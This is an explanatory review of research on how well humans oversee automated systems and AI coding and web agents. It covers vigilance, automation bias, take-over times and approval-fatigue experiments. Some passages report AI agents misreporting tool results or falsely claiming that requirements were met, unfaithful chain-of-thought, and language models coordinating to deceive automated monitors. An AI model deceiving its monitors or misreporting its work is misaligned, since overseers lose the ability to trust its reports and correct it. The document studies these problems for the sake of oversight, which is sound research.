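Researchers are trying to make the mechanism less opaque through interpretability, the study of what a network's internal computations represent and do. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* describes an early breakthrough in which researchers traced by hand some of the circuits in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. According to the paper, the field's most pressing problem is the amount of labour required. Researchers have identified millions of features, which are patterns of activity that seem to correspond to particular concepts. People cannot examine them all, so researchers use other language models to suggest and test what each feature means.

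An explanation of a feature can sound convincing and still be wrong. Researchers can test an explanation with causal scrubbing: they replace the parts of a computation that should not matter if the explanation is right, then check whether the model behaves as before. Using AI to explain features also creates a risk of deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a survey of the field, cites a 2025 paper by Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín on language models that coordinate to deceive this kind of automated oversight.

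*Would this change your answer? (2026)* tested whether interpretability tools help people or programs explain a model's behaviour, using experiments on what would change the model's answer to evaluate the explanations. The tools did not help, including on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, with written reasoning switched on. This does not rule out better results with other tools or on narrower tasks. But a live overseer needs information they can read quickly and trust without understanding how the system works, and the result gives little reason to think interpretability can supply it yet.

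### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This is much easier to read than a network's internal activity, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability (2026)* warns that it can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision. An overseer can rely on it only if the written steps influence the conclusion and include every important cause.

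Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what caused its answer by planting a hint in the question. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out an important cause. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing (2026)* cites a 2025 result that reasoning models acknowledged their reliance on such hints less than 20% of the time. The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Would this change your answer?* describes earlier work in which a model might answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", giving an argument each time.

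*Legibility is Not Interpretability (2026)* cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. A model that has to write out a plan for a complicated series of actions may reveal a harmful plan. On easier questions, it may settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that doesn't affect the answer. An overseer can therefore learn more from the reasoning behind a long, difficult task than from that behind a quick decision.

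Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers monitor chains of thought alongside other safeguards. They accept that some misbehaviour will escape notice, and warn that developers' design decisions could make this monitoring less useful. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

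An accurate account of the agent's reasoning would not have prevented the retry problem either. The agent might have truthfully written that it was adding retries to make the service more reliable.

### Supervising people without understanding their brains

A natural objection is that people are opaque too. Managers supervise employees successfully without understanding their brains, so it is unclear why an AI agent should have to be more transparent than a person.

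The objection is right that an overseer does not always need to understand the mechanism. Managers also rely on things such as an employee's track record, the concepts they share with the employee and the employee's accountability for mistakes. These apply to AI agents to different degrees.

A track record is the kind of evidence that carries over best from people to AI, and in one respect it works better for AI, because a company can give a model thousands of test tasks, far more than it could give a job applicant. If the model makes no errors in 300 independent tasks, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate on similar tasks is below 1%. The company would need about 30,000 error-free tasks to be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

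However, the tasks have to resemble the real work, and somebody has to be able to recognise the errors. Three years of good service from the retry code would be little evidence of how it would behave in the first serious database outage. A new version of a model may behave differently under the same name, so an earlier record may no longer apply. If one model writes the code for all three layers, it may repeat the same mistake in each, so its successes are weaker evidence than the same number of successes from independent programmers.

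Language models only partly share the concepts people rely on to understand requests. If a manager asks an employee to tidy up the customer database, both understand that the customers' records should still be there when the work is done. Language models learn from human writing and often interpret such requests sensibly, but their mistakes can be unlike those of a competent employee. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that invent tools that do not exist or misreport what a real tool returned. Managers have a lifetime's experience of how people misjudge their own motives and sometimes lie about them, but they have had much less time to learn when to distrust a model's fluent explanation.

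Accountability hardly applies to the AI agent itself. An employee who causes harm may lose their job or end up in court, and knowing this gives them a reason to be careful or ask for help. A company can withdraw or retrain a model, but nobody can assume that this prospect makes the model more careful. Legal liability can still give the company and its staff a reason to be careful, but only if someone can find out what went wrong. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability.

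The comparison with people also supports real-time oversight less than it first seems to. Most employers protect a database by limiting who can change it, testing new code and releasing it gradually, rather than by watching programmers type. Company boards do something similar on a larger scale. Manheim and Homewood point out that overseeing an organisation includes making sure its internal controls are well designed and working, which a board can do without watching each employee.

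## Experiments on people monitoring automated systems

Most experiments on how well people monitor machines bear on a prediction about operators in process industries such as chemicals. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation takes away the practice and awareness a person needs to intervene. Designers automate what they can, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Someone who only watches gets no practice, and the sense of when and how hard to correct fades first, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may make the process swing back and forth.

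Operators also lose their running picture of the plant. Those who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up this picture, but in an emergency there is no time to do this. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to take over, so the job then needs more skill than usual.

Even monitoring alone may be more than an operator can do. Bainbridge reasoned that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. They may look acceptable for too long, because an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault until it no longer can.

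Laboratory experiments have tested lapses in attention and awareness much better than loss of skill. Attention and awareness can slip within an hour, which is short enough to observe in an experiment, but skills fade over months or years.

### Attention over a long watch

Bainbridge's evidence on attention came from Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who wanted to know how long wartime radar operators could keep searching for submarines. In his clock test, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one per second. They had to press a key whenever it took a double step, which happened about a dozen times every half-hour. They missed about 15% of these in the first half-hour and about a quarter in each half-hour after that. Researchers have since observed this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, in tasks such as detecting computer intrusions and operating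 semi-automated trains.

Bainbridge concluded that it is "impossible for even a highly motivated human being" to watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is a strong reading of Mackworth's results, because his observers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end. An overseer with that detection rate would be useful against small faults that recur, since they would probably notice a later one, but would not be reliable enough to guard against a single fault that does permanent damage.

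### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists sort an overseer's decisions into four kinds. Stopping the system for a real fault is a hit, and letting a fault through is a miss. Stopping it when nothing is wrong is a false alarm, and letting sound work continue is a correct rejection.

Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions in a week, of which ten are faulty. An overseer who stops it readily might catch 80% of the faults and wrongly stop 2% of the sound actions. That makes eight hits and about 200 false alarms, so 25 of every 26 stops turn out to be unnecessary. After some weeks of this, the overseer may want stronger evidence before stopping anything. If they cut the false alarms to 0.2% while remaining just as good at telling faulty actions from sound ones, a standard model of detection predicts that they will catch only about half of the faults. (The model assumes that the apparent evidence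 of a fault follows bell curves of equal width for sound and faulty actions.)

| In 10,000 actions, ten of them faulty | Stops readily | Stops reluctantly |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 8 | 5 |
| Misses | 2 | 5 |
| False alarms | 200 | 20 |
| Share of stops that were justified | 4% | 20% |

An overseer who approves everything without looking makes only ten mistakes in 10,000 decisions, while the reluctant overseer makes 25 and the ready one 202. A manager who grades overseers by the percentage of correct decisions will therefore give the highest grade to the one who checks nothing.

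People do become more reluctant to report faults when faults are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later attributed much of this "low-prevalence effect" to a change of threshold like the one in the table, because false alarms fell along with hits.

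Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that some of the misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no" key. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group then found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when volunteers could correct their answers. An overseer who has approved an irreversible action cannot correct that decision.

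Because of this effect, people tend to oversee more reliable systems less effectively, but those systems may still be safer overall. With the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues measured, cutting the share of faulty items from 50% to 1% would reduce undetected faults from 3.5 to 0.3 per 100 items.

### Complacency

An overseer usually has other work to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share switched between low and high every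 ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people who monitored an automated routine while doing two other tasks were substantially worse at noticing its failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. The failures were therefore visible, and the people with other tasks probably missed them because they had stopped looking often enough. A developer who answers email while a coding agent works is in much the same position. The good result for undivided attention is consistent with Mackworth's finding that observers' performance declined after the first half-hour, because each of these sessions lasted only about that long.

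"Complacency" may be an unfair word for this. Someone with three tasks has to look away from something, and it is sensible to look away from whatever has needed the least attention. But even a rare failure can do great harm if it is missed, and the person can't learn how much from a quiet half-hour.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review treats automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, as an overlapping problem in which attention also plays a central part. Automation bias can affect teams too, so adding a colleague may help less than a manager expects.

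### Losing track of the situation

Psychologists use "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects it. Participants made navigation decisions for a simulated car trip with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed, leaving them to decide alone. Those who had relied on automation took longer to decide after the failure. Participants under full automation had noticed the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. The loss was smaller for people who had kept some part in the decisions.

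In 2014 Onnasch led a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation generally improved performance while it worked. Nine of the experiments measured how people coped when it broke down, and in five of these, people who had been given more automation coped worse. The penalty was greatest where the automation had moved from analysing information to choosing the action. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, since taller trees fall harder. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

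Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubted that the pattern applies to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four, with air traffic controllers, found no effect on any measure. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station. More automation increased the crews' situation awareness and did not make them worse at handling failures.

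Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation in that experiment never failed. It guided the crews through their procedures, and the fault was a broken valve in the simulated plant. This is a serious objection, because a working aid ought to help people deal with a broken valve. Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered rather than what the readings were, that there were only eight crews in each condition, and that the operators' ratings suggested they felt more out of the loop with more automation. On this evidence, the lumberjack effect is fairly well established for novices doing simple tasks, but Wickens and colleagues call the question open for experts in complex work.

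### Taking back control of a car

Driving studies provide by far the most measurements of how fast people can step in. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average time from a warning or visible hazard to the driver's first response was 2.72 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres a second travels about 82 metres. Averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

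Drivers took about 1.3 seconds longer to take over when they were holding a phone or another device, and about 1.4 seconds longer when the warning was purely visual than when it included sound. They were also about a second slower the first time they had to take over than the second. Giving drivers more time made them take longer. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it reflects when drivers chose to take over more than how fast they could. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes simulations in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency.

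Here too, the average doesn't show how slow the slowest people are. Reaction times have a long tail of late responses, and Zhang and colleagues note that studies left people who never reacted out of the average.

In these studies, timing stops when the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that some researchers stop timing even earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others wait for a deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Neither event shows that the driver understands what is happening. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which hurried drivers responded quickly but braked or swerved dangerously hard.

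Drivers take much longer to regain control of a car than to make a first movement. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, used a driving simulator that handed back control either at regular intervals or when drivers had been looking away from the road. From the movements of the car and the drivers' eyes, they estimated that people need about 15 seconds to resume control, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 450 metres. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites research in which drivers understood their surroundings best with 16 to 30 seconds' notice.

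Liang and colleagues found recommendations that a car give its driver five to 15 seconds' warning to take over. On average, these allowed 2.65 seconds for the take-over itself and another six as a buffer. The researchers don't recommend giving as much notice as possible, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

Cars on sale can give drivers far less warning than they need to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes 2025 tests of two vehicles in situations that their steering could not handle. The cars warned the driver about half a second before leaving the lane, which is less than a quarter of the average take-over time. A driver who waited for the warning would probably have reacted too late, though an attentive one might have seen the problem coming.

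Researchers disagree about whether partial automation makes drivers less attentive. Vasta and Biondi (2025) write in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier experiments found drivers looking away from the road much more often, while others did not.

### Short sessions and staged faults

The take-over experiments have biases in both directions. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions. People take over about one second faster on their second attempt than on their first, so the averages probably underestimate how long drivers would need in a real surprise. But nearly all the studies used simulators, and some participants may not have hurried because a crash would hurt nobody. Zhang and colleagues trust simulators more to show which factors slow people down than to measure exact take-over times.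 Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 take-overs recorded by four manufacturers, which averaged only 1.14 seconds, but these may involve test drivers, whose job is to watch for trouble.

Faults are also far more common in experiments than in real operation. If only one action in 10,000 were faulty, an experiment would need an enormous number of participants, so experimenters stage several faults in an afternoon. This makes monitoring easier than it is during the long uneventful stretches before a real accident, such as the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. But students who learned the task that morning may miss faults that an experienced operator would recognise. An experiment can therefore show that attention declines or that a warning helps, but its miss rate cannot be applied to a power station or a software company.

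None of these sessions lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's claim about fading skill. Mitchell and colleagues apply that claim to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite recent research linking sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking and lost skills. These findings make the claim plausible, but they come from a range of tasks, including essay writing, and effects on people who write with AI may not carry over to people who supervise it.

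### Remedies that experimenters have tried

Rest counters the vigilance decrement. When Mackworth's observers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour off, they kept up their early performance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents, but each new overseer has to catch up. If this takes the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge described for plant operators, someone on a half-hour watch would spend at least half of it catching up. Rotation suits jobs in which each item can be judged separately, such as checking luggage, better than jobs with a long history to follow.

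Parasuraman and colleagues showed that varying a machine's reliability keeps people alert, but no company would want to make its product worse for ten minutes in every 20. Bainbridge had already warned that deliberately making a computer fail more often would destroy the operator's trust in it. Airports use a milder version of this method, inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Adding 90 harmless test faults to the 10,000 actions in the earlier example would raise the share of faulty items from 0.1% to 1%. Wolfe's volunteers still missed 30% of targets at that level, so a large improvement would require many more test faults, and the overseer would have to deal with every one.

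The effect of training depends on what people practise. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. But in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some trainees experience an automated aid's failures instead of just telling them it could fail. Those trainees checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although some people still followed wrong advice.

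Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Well-drilled responses can give operators more time in a fairly fast emergency. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would work, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. No trainer can simulate an unknown fault, so operators can only learn general strategies for dealing with one. The most dependable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

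Another remedy is to leave a decision with the person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer released the weapon. People responded faster on a monitoring task when the pilot kept the final decision than under full automation. This fits the meta-analysis, in which the worst penalties occurred when automation took over choosing the action. The experiment is weaker evidence about people who approve hundreds of similar requests, because they may develop approval fatigue.

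Designers can also show the operator more of what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* that this helped when the automation controlled individual components of a plant. They could not reproduce the benefit when the automation carried out procedure steps by itself, and they advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent.

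## Experiments on people approving and reviewing the work of AI agents

Most experiments on monitoring have used simulated cockpits, cars and control rooms. Overseeing a coding agent is a different job. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use such agents, divides the job into judging the code an agent produces and judging the actions it takes along the way, whose effects may never appear in the code. Developers might spend a few seconds reviewing a command and an hour reviewing the finished program.

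### Approving commands

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company replaced this default with an automated check for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the check with human approval.

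Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were under evaluation but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.)

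Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. The testers' late-session rate was only slightly above the 3% of all permission prompts that users refuse in real use, even though the testers' commands were obviously dangerous.

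Fatigue during the session explains only part of this. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so a company with fresh reviewers would still miss most of them. Some testers may have been in the habit of clicking "approve" in their own work, and others may have read the command without understanding it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research showing that people pay less attention to warnings that keep appearing, and that showing people a permission request does not ensure that they understand it.

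The decline from 17% to 5% may also overstate the effect of fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different stages. Careless readers probably get through prompts faster, so they would be more likely to reach 50. Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the command that late.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers protecting their own files might take more care. Anthropic was also testing its own product, so it had an interest in the result. It does not say how it chose the commands. It also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the check, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

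Other features of the design should have helped the testers. They knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many real ones are not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that prompts show a command but not its effects on the user's files, so someone who approves the routine-looking `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code that file contains to run. Planting only one command per tester was also realistic, because several would have made them more alert. Even if working developers caught dangerous commands four times as often as these testers, they would still approve nearly half of them.

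In this experiment, keeping a person as a second safeguard behind the automated check would have added very little. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of them. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, testers would have refused about 16. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

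### One dangerous command in a thousand

Suppose that one command in every 1,000 is dangerous, so that 100,000 commands include 100 dangerous ones. At the rates Anthropic measured, the results would be:

| Who or what decides | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands that pass |
|---|---|---|
| A person who has already seen 50 or more prompts | 5 | 95 |
| The average tester | 14 | 86 |
| A person early in a session | 17 | 83 |
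| The automated check | 89 | 11 |

If people spend only five seconds on each prompt, they need about 139 hours to get through 100,000 prompts. At the average rate, they spend roughly ten hours approving commands for each dangerous one they stop.

Now take a single developer who approves 100 commands a day for 250 working days. About 25 of these commands will be dangerous. The average tester would let through about 22 of them and the automated check about three. If any one of them could destroy something irreplaceable, the check is not good enough either, because its chance of stopping all 25 is only about 5%. A 95% chance of getting through the year without a dangerous command passing would require a detection rate of about 99.8%. (This assumes that the check is equally likely to miss each command.)

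The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, and many dangerous commands would do less damage than the worst case. But human approval at these rates would stop only a small share of dangerous commands, however common they are.

### Code that passes its tests

Reviewers of finished code have more time than people who approve commands, and they can test the code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short tasks to complete with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that visibly failed its tests for another, and, for the remaining task, code with a silent defect that broke one of the stated requirements.

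Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

One task was to add up members' charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The defective code ignored refunds as well, so a member who paid £50 and then got it all back would still have a total of £50. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this. A reviewer had to think to test a refund, or spot the mistake in the code. Nine of the 12 people who faced this defect resolved it.

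Another task was to merge overlapping class times. The agent had written "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so a class ending at ten and another starting at ten were merged into one. Only one person in 12 fixed this bug.

Overall, participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, so it was a poor indicator of whether they had succeeded.

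Few of the failures came from doing nothing. The researchers traced where each attempt broke down:

| What happened in the 43 failures | Number |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
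| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In more than half of the failures, therefore, the checks were general and did not address the specific requirement the code had broken. The task brief described the correct behaviour, but participants still had to work out which part of it the tests had left out.

Participants checked about as often in the second round as in the first, but their checks were better aimed and they interpreted the results better. Between rounds, they had seen their first-round results, and one said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. The first round is probably a better guide to everyday work, because nobody has just warned the reviewer there.

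Even the first-round figure may not apply to a software company. The programs were short, which should make defects easier to find than in a large system. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so seemed to need less effort. A professional might try harder on code that customers will use. The rate also depends heavily on which defects the experimenters choose, as the refund and timetable tasks show.

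### Following what an agent did

Many agents show a trace, a running list of their steps and reasons, so that people can find errors without repeating the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well traces help, with 12 people in each, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Its user can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions.

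In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The trace contained a lot of text, and several participants looked mainly at the final result.

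The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the trace for people checking a finished task. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The displays were used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. A sensible plan, such as visiting the right website and comparing prices, can still fail because the agent misreads one number.

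For the final study, the researchers built a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants judged some answers with this display and others with the ordinary trace. They found errors faster with the new display, taking about 230 seconds instead of 271, but their overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%.

The published figures imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24, and that this small gain came from two correct answers they had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of seven with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

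The researchers suspect that green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this false confidence. They had prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got ticks. The study had too few participants to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy, but it does show that people can feel better informed without catching more errors.

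Participants in that last study reviewed finished work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to putting people on the loop in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built shopping, social media and video websites containing dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as pre-selected consent to share data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw eight recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Participants could pause a recording, and letting it continue counted as approval.

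According to the text of the study, oversight improved results in 14 of the 16 tasks. Its table of results shows a smaller benefit: people avoided the manipulation more often in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. These five designs caused overseers the most trouble:

| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
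| Confusingly worded questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Apparently compulsory registration | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so the fall from 40% to 25% for registration could easily be chance.

Tang and colleagues also tested Operator without an overseer. It avoided the other 11 designs, and on these five it stopped to ask the user what to do. Overseers avoided the 11 at least 91% of the time, so most of their failures came on the five where Operator had asked for a decision. Much of the apparent benefit of oversight may also have come from Operator, because the study compared overseers with people working without it.

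Watching the agent narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product it had selected and missed manipulative claims about the others. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and eight described often missing actions because they were switching between its written plan and the moving web page. Participants still avoided some manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. Stopping is a sensible precaution, but in everyday use the person would then have to finish the task another way.

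### Trusting too much and too little

In Tang's experiment, people tended to accept whatever the agent did unless something looked wrong. An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows that oversight can also fail when people often reject a machine's advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some chose alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

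The researchers paid the professionals based on the performance of an applicant they had chosen. They also told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic. Participants were still as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. They tended to favour women without AI, but discriminated against women when using the generic system. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

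Yet participants did not follow either system very closely. Even when a system rated one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a system's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences, so their scepticism was not directed at the advice that most deserved it.

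Other people may follow biased advice more closely. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. As the headline suggests, their choices tended to follow the bias. The two experiments used different tasks and participants, so they don't show how often people follow AI in general.

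Experimenters can easily mistake other failures for automation bias, such as never looking for evidence against a system's output. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the clearest candidates for automation bias are the five cases in which participants produced evidence of a defect and did not act on it, though even these may have been misunderstandings. The 23 cases of general checking are closer to complacency or a lack of relevant knowledge. To establish automation bias, researchers would also need to test whether people judge the same work differently when they think a person produced it, since a reviewer might be just as easy on a colleague's code.

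The Joint Research Centre's results suggest that warning overseers not to trust AI too much could make them reject more good advice without catching more bad advice. Professionals in that study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system and for feedback on whether decisions had been right. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the experiment by the Commission's EU Policy Lab, recommends monitoring the results of decisions as well as relying on individual overseers.

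A much larger body of evidence also shows that adding a person does not reliably improve an AI system's decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The loss was 0.27 in tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options, as an approval prompt does.

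Comparing an AI's performance with and without a human overseer shows what the overseer adds. An overseer who slightly lowered average accuracy might still be well worth having if they stopped the one disastrous decision. These experiments do not show how often that happens.

### What expertise, time and visible failures change

In the experiments with agents, taking part in a review did not reliably lead people to find errors. People accepted 46% of the wrong answers in Grunde-McLaughlin's final study, left 61% of the silent defects unresolved in *Looks Fine to Me*, and approved 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Yet nearly all of the programmers, for example, had done more checking than the rules required. The tasks are too different to rank these figures against each other.

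Expertise in the work itself helps, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference in *Looks Fine to Me*. The six beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects they faced, compared with 39.1% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57.1% for the seven advanced ones. Even the advanced programmers missed more than two defects in five. The beginner and advanced groups were small, so the differences between skill levels are uncertain.

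The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern. When people outperformed the AI, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI outperformed people, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. If so, human review will add less as AI outperforms more reviewers.

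The evidence on time is harder to interpret. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But someone who finds a defect then has to fix it, which must account for some of the extra time. Extra time may also not help if people spend it on the wrong check. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on the timetable task and 6.1 on the refund task, yet resolved far fewer of the timetable defects.

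Participants who resolved a defect spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during that time, so a company that measured reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could mistake careful work for idleness. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably predicted who would find a defect.

Visible failures may make people more careful, at least briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came immediately after code that had visibly failed its tests, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. The order of tasks also affected which defects participants faced, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. In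 their earlier interviews, one person recalled an AI system citing a non-existent article, which "snapped me out of it".

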